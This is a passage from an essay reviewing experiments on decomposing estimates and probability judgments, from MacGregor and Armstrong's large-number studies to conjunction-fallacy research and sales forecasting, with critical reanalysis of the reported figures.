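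The researchers also found that false beliefs could seriously bias the results. Someone who thinks the United States has 2 billion people will get answers several times too high for film, tobacco and anything else they calculate from the population. A good decomposition written by someone else doesn't correct that belief, but it does show which quantities matter. From the film questions, for example, a student learns that sales depend on how many families own cameras and what share of the cameras are Polaroids. Part of the gain in the 1975 and 1988 experiments may therefore have come from the researchers' understanding of the problem, which a person breaking up an unfamiliar question alone won't have.

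Someone who estimates a quantity both directly and in parts has to decide what to do with the two answers. Raiffa wanted experts to think harder when the answers disagreed. MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1991) had people make estimates by different methods and then reconcile them. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants mostly averaged, and their revised estimates generally fell between the two originals.

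Averaging a direct guess and a decomposed estimate is reasonable when nobody knows which method is better. A number between the two is never further from the truth than the worse estimate, and it may be closer than either if one is too high and the other too low. But if the direct guess is 1 million, the decomposed estimate is 100 million and the truth is 120 million, any number between the estimates is less accurate than the decomposed one. When estimates are this far apart, the type of average also matters, since the arithmetic mean is 50.5 million and the geometric mean is 10 million.

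In his 2001 handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor recommends collecting several estimates and, where possible, several decompositions of the same problem, then combining the results. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, cite separate evidence for combining forecasts in general, from a review of 30 studies in which it reduced error by 12% compared with the average error of the individual forecasts.

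### Large numbers and ordinary ones

By the early 1990s, decomposition looked safe and widely useful. MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that its success depended on the kind of question researchers had been asking. They thought it would help when the true answer was a very large number and people were very unsure of it. They reasoned that people have no feel for such numbers, and that splitting up the question lets them work with smaller ones.

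Their own embarrassing example was a misprint in the 1975 paper, which originally gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion. Armstrong and his coauthors missed the error in proofreading, and other papers repeated the figure without questioning it, although it would mean more than 10,000 cards for every person in Philadelphia.

Decomposition helps little when people already have a good idea of a quantity, even a large one. People who know that the Sun is 93 million miles away have no reason to calculate the distance. The students already had a good idea of the number of American families in 1970, which was 57 million, so decomposition barely helped them estimate it.

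MacGregor and Armstrong first went back to the 16 problems from 1988. They picked out six with answers of more than seven digits on which people disagreed widely: welfare cases, imported cars, spending on alcohol, mail, gasoline and cigarettes. Decomposition reduced the median error ratio on these from 99.3 to 3.0. On five problems with smaller answers and more agreement (the numbers of physicians, marriages, alcoholics, university employees and hospital employees), decomposition raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. The other five problems fit neither group.

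The 1975 problems, sorted the same way, fit the prediction less well. The median error ratio for film, tobacco and the contest fell from 18.0 to 5.7, as predicted. But the ratio for the dropout question also fell, from 5.4 to 2.3, even though its answer of 2.69 million was too small to count as extreme.

The fall from 99.3 to 3.0 describes the error of groups, not individuals. For the 1988 data, MacGregor and Armstrong took the geometric mean of everyone's estimates and compared that with the truth. If the truth is 10 million and two people guess 1 million and 100 million, each is wrong by a factor of ten, yet their geometric mean is exactly right. So one person decomposing a problem alone shouldn't expect to be wrong by only a factor of three. MacGregor and Armstrong also drew the line between the two classes after the data had been collected. Because people disagreed more about larger numbers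 (the correlation was about 0.75), the reanalysis can't separate the effect of size from that of uncertainty.

They therefore ran a new experiment, in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and randomly assigned them to direct or decomposed questions. Four of the ten problems had answers of four digits or fewer, and the other six had answers of seven digits or more. The table gives the geometric mean of individual error ratios. The last column divides the direct ratio by the decomposed one, so a number above 1 means decomposition helped. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

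| Problem | True answer | Direct | Decomposed | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3* |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1* |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20* |
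| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Athletic shoes made per year, in pairs | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50* |
| Men's pants made per year, in pairs | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| World wheat production per year, in bushels | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6* |

Decomposition improved accuracy on five of the six large numbers and reduced it on three of the four small ones.

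The wheat problem best met MacGregor and Armstrong's conditions, because the target was obscure and people agreed more about the parts than about the whole. The middle half of the direct answers ran from about 15 million bushels to 30 billion, a factor of 2,000. Decomposition removed most of the absurdly low answers, and the middle half then ran from 4.5 billion to 35 billion, a factor of eight.

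At least three quarters of the decomposed answers were still above the official answer of 4.2 billion, but that answer is probably wrong. World harvests in the early 1990s were around 550 million tonnes, or roughly 20 billion bushels. If that is the right figure, it falls inside the middle half of the decomposed answers, and decomposition did even better than the table suggests. (The bank question has a similar problem. MacGregor and Armstrong date the 4,004 failures to 1993, when only a few dozen American banks failed. The number fits 1933.)

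Decomposition failed on the question about Argentine immigrants for the opposite reason. People could already make a fair guess. The middle half of the direct answers ran from 2,000 to 20,000, and the truth was 2,800. But people disagreed as much about each part as about the whole, as MacGregor and Armstrong point out, and the errors in the parts were not independent. The middle half of the recombined answers ran from 4,000 to 550,000, so more than three quarters of them were too high, many by a factor of a hundred or more.

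Decomposition raised the estimates in both cases, as it did for nine of the experiment's ten problems, judging by the midpoint of the middle half of the answers on a logarithmic scale. The increase for *TV Guide* was slight. Raising estimates helps when direct guesses are far too low, as they were for most of the large numbers. At least three quarters of the direct answers were too low for the area of the United States, auto accidents and men's pants. A quarter of the participants put the country's area at 10,000 square miles or less, about the size of Vermont. But the direct guesses about Argentine immigrants already tended to be too high, so raising them made them worse. Some of decomposition's apparent advantage for large numbers may simply come from correcting a tendency to guess low.

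### How large the gain is

MacGregor and Armstrong summarize the results for the six large-number problems as an approximately 20-fold improvement in accuracy. They subtracted the decomposed error ratio from the direct one for each problem and took the median difference, 19.78. But subtracting the ratios doesn't measure how many times more accurate the estimates became. The difference is 20 when the error ratio falls from 1,000 to 980, which is barely an improvement, and also when it falls from 21 to 1, which makes the estimate exactly right.

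Dividing the ratios gives a more modest result. The two middle improvement factors among the six problems are 1.7 and 6.6, so the median is about 3.4 using their geometric mean or 4.2 using their ordinary average. Decomposition would typically reduce an error of a factor of 40 to a factor of about ten. Only three of the five improvements were statistically significant on their own. The combined test was highly significant, but MacGregor and Armstrong note that it overstates the strength of the evidence because the estimates were not fully independent.

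The same correction makes the harm to ordinary estimates look smaller. MacGregor and Armstrong report that decomposition increased the median error on the four small-number problems by 458%, but this is again a difference between error ratios (4.58) written as a percentage. Dividing the ratios instead shows that error on the median problem grew by a factor of about 1.4. Similarly, they report 50% more error after decomposition on the five ordinary problems from 1988, but the error ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.3, an increase of only 28%.

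Much of the harm came from the question about Argentine immigrants, the only ordinary question that decomposition made significantly less accurate. Estimates for the questions about presidents and bank failures got worse by amounts that could easily be chance, and the estimate of the coin's circumference became significantly more accurate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that decomposition can make a reasonable guess much worse, but weak evidence that it usually does so when the answer is a small number.

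The largest gain in the table is also doubtful. According to the paper's quartiles, a quarter of the decomposed answers about auto accidents were at or below 1.2 million, too low by a factor of at least 20, and another quarter were at or above 63 million, too high by a factor of at least 2.6. Even if everyone else had been exactly right, the geometric mean of the error ratios would be at least about 2.7, so either the reported 1.86 or the quartiles must be wrong. Decomposition almost certainly helped, since most direct answers were too low by a factor of at least 16, but the improvement was at most about 35-fold if the quartiles are right.

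How much decomposition helps with "extreme" numbers also depends on how "extreme" is defined. MacGregor and Armstrong counted a number as extreme if it had more than seven digits in the reanalysis, then changed the rule to seven or more for the new experiment. The change affected only one problem, the area of the United States, which has seven digits and produced the second-largest gain. Under the original rule, five extreme problems remain, with a median improvement factor of 1.7. By the researchers' own method of subtraction, the headline figure would have been 7.38 instead of 19.78.

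MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge that their definition is somewhat arbitrary, and that the number of digits depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco is about 2,600 miles, or more than 160 million inches. A sensible person asked for the distance in inches would estimate the miles and multiply by 63,360. This decomposition works very well because the person knows one factor exactly and can judge the other more easily than the product. Counting the digits of the answer is only a rough way to detect such cases.

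Among the small-number problems, the decompositions for Argentine immigrants and bank failures also introduced a nine-digit number, the population of the United States, into questions that had none. The researchers assumed that people would know it, but the median answer was wrong by a factor of 1.97 in one problem and 1.42 in the other. In practice, an estimator would look up the population, but decomposition would probably still have been less accurate than direct guessing. Even if looking it up had reduced the final error by the full factor of 1.97, the error ratio for immigrants would have been about 24, five times as large as for direct guesses. For bank failures it would have been about 14, compared with 10.45 for direct guesses.

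Later summaries report much smaller gains than 20-fold. Green and colleagues report that MacGregor's 2001 chapter covered 15 tests from three studies and found a 42% reduction in error under high uncertainty, equivalent to dividing the error by 1.7. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, cite a review of 16 studies, all of which found that decomposition improved accuracy. The eight that measured the size of the improvement found an average of 35%. However, counting whole studies can hide losses on particular problems. In the 1994 experiment, decomposition made people less accurate on four of the ten problems and more accurate on the other six.

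All ten answers in that experiment were also greater than 1. MacGregor and Armstrong note that extreme values can also be very small, such as an American's chance of dying from botulism in the next year, which they put at one in 100 million, but they didn't ask anyone to estimate it. Green and colleagues nevertheless recommend decomposition for both very large and very small numbers. They may be right, but this experiment can't show that decomposition helps people estimate a small probability, such as a small probability of AI catastrophe.

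### Confidence and the decision to decompose

MacGregor and Armstrong also tested how well participants judged their own accuracy, by asking for the probability that each estimate was within 10% of the truth. Those who answered directly expected to be that close 38.9% of the time, but 10.9% of their answers were. Those who broke the problem into parts expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%.

MacGregor and Armstrong count this as a modest gain in calibration, because the gap between the expected and actual share of answers within 10% shrank from 28.0 to 23.6 percentage points. But both groups expected about 3.6 times as many close answers as they achieved. The gap shrank because people were less confident after decomposing, even though their share of close answers fell slightly. Decomposition did make estimates of large numbers less likely to be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

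Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a decomposition has worked. Decomposition clearly improved accuracy on the wheat problem, but people expected to be within 10% of the truth about 20% of the time with either method. Confidence differed most on the number of presidents, where the average expectation was 64.4% for direct answers and 35.2% for decomposed ones, although the two methods were about equally accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work may have made the questions seem harder. They later thought they should have asked how difficult each part was, as Henrion and colleagues had in a separate experiment.

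MacGregor and Armstrong proposed a procedure for deciding when to decompose:

1. Ask people how much they know about the quantity, or how accurately they think they can estimate it. If the problem is important, also measure how widely their estimates are spread.
2. If uncertainty is high, have about 20 people make a trial estimate. Consider decomposition if the geometric mean of the top quarter of their answers has seven or more digits.
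3. Compare the spread of the direct estimates with the spread for the parts and for the recombined answer. If the direct estimates are closer together, use them. Otherwise decompose.

The last step does surprisingly well on its own when applied to MacGregor and Armstrong's data. Choosing whichever version gave the narrower spread of final answers would have picked the more accurate method on nine of the ten problems. Those nine include *TV Guide*, where going by the number of digits would have picked the wrong method, and the half-dollar, which the second step would have ruled out. A rule based on digits alone would have been right on eight. Ten problems, several of them near ties, are too few to prove that spread is the better guide, and MacGregor and Armstrong designed the procedure after seeing these results.

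The exception was auto accidents. The direct answers were closer together than the decomposed ones, so the rule would have favored the direct answers, even though most of them were far too low. Comparing spreads can show that people are guessing at random, but it can't detect a mistake they share.

The procedure also takes a lot of work, because a panel of people has to answer both versions of the question. That may be worthwhile for a company deciding whether to build a factory. A person working alone has no spread to measure and has to judge whether the parts are easier to estimate. MacGregor's *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* comes closer to addressing that situation. It recommends decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as numbers in the millions or amounts in an unfamiliar unit, and only when the estimator can judge the parts more accurately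 or more confidently than the whole. Confidence is easier to check than accuracy, but the participants in the 1994 experiment were overconfident, expecting more than three times as many close answers as they achieved.

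## Experiments on judging probabilities

A person who is unsure how much film Americans used can give a range instead of a single number, such as a 50% chance that it was between 20 and 60 million packs. Experiments on such ranges are similar to those on film and wheat, but the task is very different from estimating a chain of probabilities. Researchers have tested decomposition much less often on the probabilities of events than on quantities.

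### Ranges for quantities

To get a range by decomposition, the estimator gives a range for each component. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each component, multiplies the values and records the spread of the products. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) compared direct judgments of almanac quantities with two forms of decomposition, and neither form made people more accurate or better calibrated. But in *The Use of Decomposition in Probability Assessments of Continuous Variables* (Hora, Dodd and Hora, 1993), people judged three quantities directly and through two decompositions, and the decomposed judgments were much better calibrated.

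MacGregor and Armstrong thought Hora and colleagues' result fitted their theory about large numbers, because all three answers in that study, including the 1986 sales of Longs drugstores in Hawaii, had at least eight digits. But the theory doesn't explain why decomposition failed for Henrion and colleagues. Their experiment avoided one of the problems that MacGregor and Armstrong had a year later, because it gave participants the population of the United States instead of making them guess it. Participants also reported that the components were easier to estimate than the whole. Either they were mistaken, or the gain was too small to offset the errors from combining the estimates.

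Both results are mathematically possible. Raiffa's experts gave 50% ranges that contained the truth only about a third of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, such ranges are about 64% as wide as they should be. If someone's ranges for four components are all this narrow and the errors are unrelated, multiplying the components doubles both the width of the stated range and the typical error, measured in logs. The recombined range is still 64% as wide as it should be and still contains the truth a third of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 but the ranges are combined as if they were unrelated, the result contains the truth only about 22% of the time. So unless errors in the parts tend to offset one another, decomposition improves calibration only when people are less overconfident about the parts than about the whole. They may have been for drugstore sales in Hawaii but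 not for Henrion and colleagues' almanac questions.

Three quantities is also a very small sample. If 100 people give ranges for the same three quantities, researchers have 300 ranges but only three true values to check them against. When one of those values is surprisingly high, most of the direct ranges miss it, and any decomposition that raises estimates will look well calibrated. Decomposition raised them on nine of the ten problems in the 1994 experiment. Hora and colleagues' result is therefore much stronger evidence about their three quantities than about decomposition in general.

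### Averages over scenarios

Conditioned assessment more closely resembles a chain of multiplied probabilities, because people judge the probability of an event. For example, a student judging whether Norway has more people than Denmark could estimate how likely this is if Oslo is larger than Copenhagen, and how likely it is if Oslo isn't.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) reports two experiments on this method. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, and the researchers compared direct answers with averages based on a related event. They gave the questionnaire more than once to see how much the answers varied, and measured accuracy with a quadratic score, the family that includes the Brier score. The averages varied less than the direct answers and were more accurate.

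The researchers give two reasons. Averaging cancels some of the random error, as the formulas for scenario averages predict. It also makes answers less extreme, which helps because the direct answers tended to be too extreme. The second effect can be large. Someone who says 95% but is right only 75% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.228. If averaging over scenarios lowers the answer to 78%, the score improves to 0.188, which is almost the best possible for events that happen 75% of the time.

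An analyst can get some of this gain without scenarios. Asking the same direct question on two days and averaging the answers also reduces random error. If records show that a group's 95% answers are right 75% of the time, the analyst can lower them. Scenarios help more than these methods only if they make people consider something relevant that they would otherwise have ignored, such as the sizes of the two capitals.

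Multiplying steps has neither of the benefits the researchers identified. A product doesn't dilute random errors as an average does, and extreme answers distort it more than they distort an average. Suppose someone says 95% whenever the right answer is 75%. The average of those answers across scenarios is 20 percentage points too high, while the product across four independent steps is 81% when it should be 32%.

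People's answers were too extreme here, whereas students in the marble experiment put likely draws too close to 0.5. Random error can produce both patterns in the same person. Suppose half of all events have a 90% chance and half have a 50% chance, and a forecaster can't always tell which is which. He says 90% for two thirds of the likelier events and one third of the others, and 50% for the rest. His forecasts for the likelier events average 77%, which is too moderate. But the events he calls 90% likely happen only 77% of the time, so those forecasts are too extreme.

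The difference matters a great deal for a chain. If six independent steps each really have a 90% chance, the probability of all six is 0.53. The forecaster's products will average only 0.20, which is too low, if his errors are unrelated. Now suppose we know only that he said 90% for each of six steps. His product of 0.53 is then too high, and the best estimate is 0.20, because some of those steps are probably 50% events that he has misjudged. Experiments that sort judgments by the true probability, as the marble experiment did, will therefore suggest a different correction from those that sort them by what people said.

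### Recombined forecasts of real events

Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (2009), use a card example to explain why recombining probabilities is appealing. The chance of drawing two aces in a row from a shuffled pack is 4/52 × 3/51, or about 0.0045. Few people could guess this figure, but many could work out each factor.

In forecasting, though, nobody knows the factors. *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) tested whether recombining still helps. It is the closest experiment to a probability chain. Thirty-six students judged the probabilities of public events in the near future, such as the pound falling below one dollar in the next two months. They judged single events, one event given another, and compound events such as "A and B" or "A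 or B", and gave their answers both as ordinary probabilities and as odds.

The researchers then used the laws of probability to calculate the compound probabilities from the simpler judgments. For "A and B", this means multiplying P(A) by P(B | A), a chain of two steps. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the students' direct forecasts of the same compound events, and no better at separating events that happened from events that didn't.

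The students also forecast compound events directly about as well as single ones, which the researchers hadn't expected. Decomposition is supposed to help because simple probabilities are easier to judge, but here they apparently weren't. Wright and colleagues concluded that their results counted against the "divide-and-conquer" reasoning behind most applications of decision theory, and that people may judge complicated combinations just as well without breaking them down. The format of the answers made more difference, with 29 of the 36 students better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

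The experiment is good evidence that recombining doesn't reliably produce a large gain in accuracy, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect. The 2009 chapter reports a single result for all the kinds of compound event together, and an error in one conditional judgment affects them in opposite ways. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 0.6, and P(B | A) is really 0.8 but a student puts it at 0.6. The recombined probability of "A and B" is then 0.36 instead of 0.48, while that of "A or B" is 0.84 instead of 0.72. The two errors average to zero, even though the estimate for "A and B" is too low by a quarter. A calibration curve might still reveal the problem, but only with enough forecasts at each probability level.

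In their 2009 chapter, Wright and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. One is that recombining magnifies any systematic error in the simple judgments, as it does in the noise model. The other is that the researchers may have split up the events differently from how the students thought about them, so the parts weren't easier to judge. Wright and colleagues recommend encouraging people to break up a problem in whatever way they prefer. That is sensible if the parts people are given feel unnatural, but the experiments on quantities give little reason to expect much benefit, since people in those experiments seemed to do better with parts that researchers had chosen.

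### Consistency and accuracy

The 1988 experiment found no significant correlation between the students' consistency and their calibration, and the 2009 chapter reports that a 1994 experiment didn't find one either. Such a correlation might have counted in favor of recombining, because a recombined forecast always agrees with its parts.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023) that these experiments were too small to show whether consistency and accuracy are related. With 36 people, a true correlation of 0.3 would be statistically significant less than half the time. They also point out that errors in opposite directions cancelled in the measure of consistency but not in the measure of accuracy, which would obscure any relationship. Later researchers did find correlations. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, for example, the most accurate 2%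 of forecasters were more consistent than the rest.

Researchers have also improved forecasts by making them consistent, usually by finding the consistent set of probabilities closest to what the person said. Suppose someone gives the Green candidate a 50% chance of becoming mayor, the Liberal 30%, and "the Green or the Liberal" 60%. The last figure should be the sum of the other two. The closest consistent set spreads the correction evenly across all three, which gives about 43%, 23% and 67%. Recombining the parts, as a chain does, would instead keep the first two figures and replace the third with 80%.

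The table shows the total squared error over the three forecasts for each possible winner.

| Winner | Original forecasts | Closest consistent set | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Liberal | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Someone else | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.98 |

The closest consistent set is slightly more accurate than the original forecasts whoever wins. Collins and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of adjustment improves accuracy whenever the probabilities have to satisfy rules of addition. Recombining has no such guarantee, and it does much better than the original forecasts if the Green or the Liberal wins but much worse if neither does, because it treats the two simple judgments as correct and discards the direct one. The proof doesn't cover chains, whose probabilities are multiplied.

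This is why some very large studies provide little evidence about chains. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people for events related to the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people who seemed more credible made the adjusted forecasts significantly more accurate. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* tested a similar adjustment on forecasts that included two-part events such as "p and q" and "p or not q". Both methods pooled many people's forecasts as well as making them consistent, and neither study compared multiplying a person's judgments of the steps with asking that person about the whole.

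Collins and colleagues also suggest that consistency can be a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon will easily give consistent answers about whether it was Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin, or one of the two. Someone who is guessing may not. But they found consistency less useful for identifying the better judges when the question format made consistency trivial. Multiplying a chain of probabilities does make it trivial, because the arithmetic guarantees that the parts agree with the whole however little the forecaster knows.

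The 2009 chapter advises analysts to at least make their judgments consistent when they forecast events so far in the future that nobody can check the forecasts against outcomes or learn from feedback. If the direct forecast conflicts with the estimates of the parts, analysts must still decide which to change.

### Combinations that people judge too likely

The best argument for multiplying probabilities is that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several. Their choices suggested that they judged the combination by the probability of its parts. They therefore overestimated the chance that every part would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

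*Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973), a review of the mental shortcuts people use, describes an experiment in which people chose between bets. One bet was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48%. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws, made the same way, from a bag in which 10% were red, although that happens 52% of the time.

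The seven draws have the same structure as a long probability chain, and here multiplication gives exactly the right answer. But the people betting knew the probability of every step, and the draws were independent. The bets also show the direction of the error but little about its size, because someone who put the chance of seven red marbles at 0.51 would have made the same bet as someone who put it at 0.9.

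Most later research has the same limitation. Psychologists have concentrated on the conjunction fallacy, which Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that people commit at least 80% of the time for some events but very rarely for others. But the fallacy is a poor measure of overestimation. If A has a probability of 0.5 and B an independent probability of 0.8, the probability of both is 0.4. A person who estimates it at 0.49 is too high by 0.09 but commits no fallacy, because 0.49 is still below 0.5. In 2013, Nilsson and colleagues wrote that hundreds of studies had examined how people judge conjunctions, but that they knew of none devoted to how well the judgments matched reality.

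They designed their own marble experiments to fill that gap. In the experiment in which students overestimated combinations by about 0.17, giving them more experience with the boxes improved their judgments of single draws. It also helped them rank the combinations, raising the correlation with the true probabilities from 0.41 to 0.62. Yet they still overestimated the combinations by almost as much as before.

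In a second experiment, 41 students saw 100 marbles drawn from each of four boxes, judged the chance of drawing a colored marble from each box, and then judged the chances of combinations of two draws. They did this three times. About half the students could see their earlier judgments written on the boxes while they judged the combinations, and the rest had to remember them. Students relying on memory overestimated the chances of the combinations by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.08 for those who could see their judgments. The typical size of the error, in either direction, was 0.29 for students relying on memory and 0.20 for the others.

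Seeing the numbers for the parts helped, but the students still had to combine them in their heads, and many did it badly. Half gave answers that fit a weighted average better than multiplication. By the last round, six of the 20 committed the conjunction fallacy more than 90% of the time, while eight did so less than 10% of the time.

Multiplying the students' estimates for single draws would probably have been much more accurate than asking them to judge the combinations. The students who relied on memory put the chance of a colored marble at 0.34, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.78 on average, when the true figures were 0.25, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.85. Multiplying these averages for each of the six possible pairs of boxes gives answers that are too high by less than 0.02 on average. Individual students were less accurate, with typical errors of about 0.15 for a single draw. If those errors were unrelated,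 the products would typically be wrong by about 0.13, compared with 0.29 for the students' own judgments of the combinations.

Multiplication probably would have helped these students a lot, but it didn't help the forecasters of 1988. One likely reason is that the students had seen each box sampled a hundred times, while the forecasters had to predict how the pound would move over the next two months. Fixing the way people combine their judgments of the parts doesn't achieve much when those judgments are poor.

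Another likely reason is that real events tend to be connected. If two independent events each have a probability of 0.5, someone who gives a 0.5 chance that both will happen is 0.25 too high. If the second event has a 0.9 chance once the first has happened, the same answer is only 0.05 too high. People who overestimate combinations of independent draws might therefore do fairly well with events that share a cause. Multiplying probabilities along a chain gives the right answer for such events only if the forecaster gets the conditional probabilities right, and Costello and Watts's model predicts that people will underestimate them.

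Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, studied repeatable and one-off events, with and without causal links between them. She also varied whether people answered in percentages or chances. Her results suggested that people switch between strategies when they judge conjunctions. If so, we can't assume that forecasts about politics or technology will be overestimates by the same amount as judgments in a marble experiment.

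### The missing test of longer chains

No published experiment appears to have compared people's direct forecasts with forecasts built from chains of four or more steps on a large set of events with known outcomes. In 2009, Wright, Bolger and Rowe still found little evidence on whether recombined probabilities are more accurate than direct ones. The main comparison they cited was the one from 1988.

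*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* is the closest test since 2015. It compared direct forecasts of a decision maker's actions with four ways of calculating them from judgments about her beliefs and aims. One of the four, EUM, made the judgments consistent but was significantly less accurate than the direct forecasts because its answers were too extreme. A rule that assumes she strictly maximizes expected utility shows how this can happen. If she needs at least a 55% chance of success to act, the rule puts the probability that she acts at 100% when she thinks success is 60% likely, and at 0% when she thinks it is 50% likely.

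With each of the four rules, around half the questions had a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%. Averaging the recombined forecasts of only those participants who had been consistent on all three questions gave a better score of 0.194. Because this procedure also selects participants and averages their answers, the improvement can't be credited to decomposition alone. The four rules also don't simply multiply the probabilities of successive steps.

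A proper test of moderately likely chains wouldn't have to be enormous. If each chain has four independent steps with a 90% chance each, all four happen 66% of the time. If people misread a tenth of what they remember, as in the noise model, the products of their step estimates will average about 0.45 and their direct forecasts about 0.62. If every forecast took exactly these values, about 130 unrelated chains would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in Brier scores. Real forecasts vary, so a real test would need more chains. Recruiting extra forecasters for the same few events wouldn't be a substitute, just as having 100 people estimate three quantities still tests only three quantities.

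Researchers would need more events to find out why a method failed than to find out that it failed, because they can check a conditional forecast only if the earlier steps happen. If each step has a 50% chance given the ones before, the first three steps all happen in only one chain in eight, so 1,000 chains would provide about 125 checks of the forecast for the fourth step.

Very small probabilities are even harder to test. Suppose chains give each of a set of unrelated events a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 1%. Among 500 events, about five should happen, while the number expected from the chains is 0.5. That difference would usually be enough to expose the error. With only 50 events, most likely none would happen, and the chains would look accurate.

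## Decomposition in business, software and geopolitical forecasting

Companies that forecast sales every month can soon compare each forecast with actual sales, so they can test a forecasting method far more often than people who forecast rare events. Their forecasters also have years of past sales figures to work from, unlike a student guessing how much film Americans used.

### Sales and other time series

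Monthly sales combine a long-run trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. Suppose an ice-cream maker's trend points to sales of 130 tonnes next July, and July sales usually run 30% above trend. The decomposed forecast is 130 × 1.3 = 169 tonnes. A manager who forecasts from the graph as a whole might mistake the usual spring rise for lasting growth, or a wet June for the start of a decline.

Edmundson (1990), in *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, tested a computer program that had people judge the components of a time series one at a time. They first estimated the trend, which the program removed from the series, and then did the same with the seasonal pattern. They made a forecast from what was left, and the program recombined the parts. The resulting forecasts were significantly more accurate than those made by unaided judgment.

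They also beat a standard statistical method that removes the seasonal pattern and then averages past values, giving more weight to recent ones. Armstrong and Green, in *Forecasting Methods and Principles*, report that three postgraduates who knew time-series analysis and the software forecast 68 monthly series with 7% less error than this method. Thirty-five novices, who forecast five series each, had 5% less. These gains are on top of any benefit from removing the seasonal pattern, which the statistical method also does. The comparison with unaided judgment is harder to interpret, because the program also did the arithmetic and redrew the graph after each step.

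Past sales are less helpful when something unusual is about to happen. Suppose a drinks company normally sells 1,000 crates a week, but next week brings a price cut, a television campaign and a heat wave. A forecaster could estimate the combined effect directly, or estimate the three effects separately as 200, 100 and 150 extra crates and add them to normal sales to get 1,450. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005), in *Forecasting support systems for the incorporation of event information*, compared these two approaches on time series disturbed by several events at once. People who had to estimate each effect separately were more accurate than people who estimated the combined effect.

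When decomposition improves a forecast, one likely reason is that separate questions stop people from overlooking an event. *The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness* (Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence, 2003) describes an earlier experiment by Webby and others in which forecasters with a decomposition tool took more information into account and were more accurate. None of the three British food and drink manufacturers that Fildes and his coauthors studied had such a tool in their software.

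Multiplying parts has improved forecasts of real series too. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum studied series whose causes push in opposite directions. Highway deaths, for example, rise as people drive more and fall as cars and roads become safer. If driving grows by 3% a year and deaths per mile fall by 5%, total deaths fall by about 2%. The researchers expected decomposition to help only under certain conditions, such as when the parts could be forecast fairly accurately. Across 800 forecasts, it more than halved the error in the nine series that met the conditions at least partly, and made little difference in the three that didn't. But the researchers used a statistical method to extrapolate the parts, so this is evidence that such splits are useful, not that people can judge the parts well.

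*Judgemental forecasting* (Lawrence, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) reviewed more than 200 studies and found surprisingly little research on decomposition from the previous 25 years. Only a few researchers, including Edmundson and Webby, had compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group that forecast the whole directly. Many others had recommended decomposition because they assumed, without evidence, that smaller judgments must be better, or because it leaves a record of the reasoning that forecasters can use to defend themselves. Such a record can show a colleague whether next week's forecast assumes a heat wave, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

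The review repeats Goodwin and Wright's warning that unfamiliar parts and fatigue can make decomposition harmful. Both are risks in business. A café owner may know from experience that about 40 people come in on a wet Monday, but never have thought about the separate effects of rain and Mondays. Fildes and colleagues note that companies commonly need forecasts for more than 10,000 products. Splitting each forecast into four parts would require more than 40,000 judgments, possibly every week.

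### Software projects

Software developers can estimate a project bottom-up, by listing the tasks, estimating the hours for each and adding them up. They can also estimate it top-down, as a whole, ideally by comparing it with similar projects they have finished.

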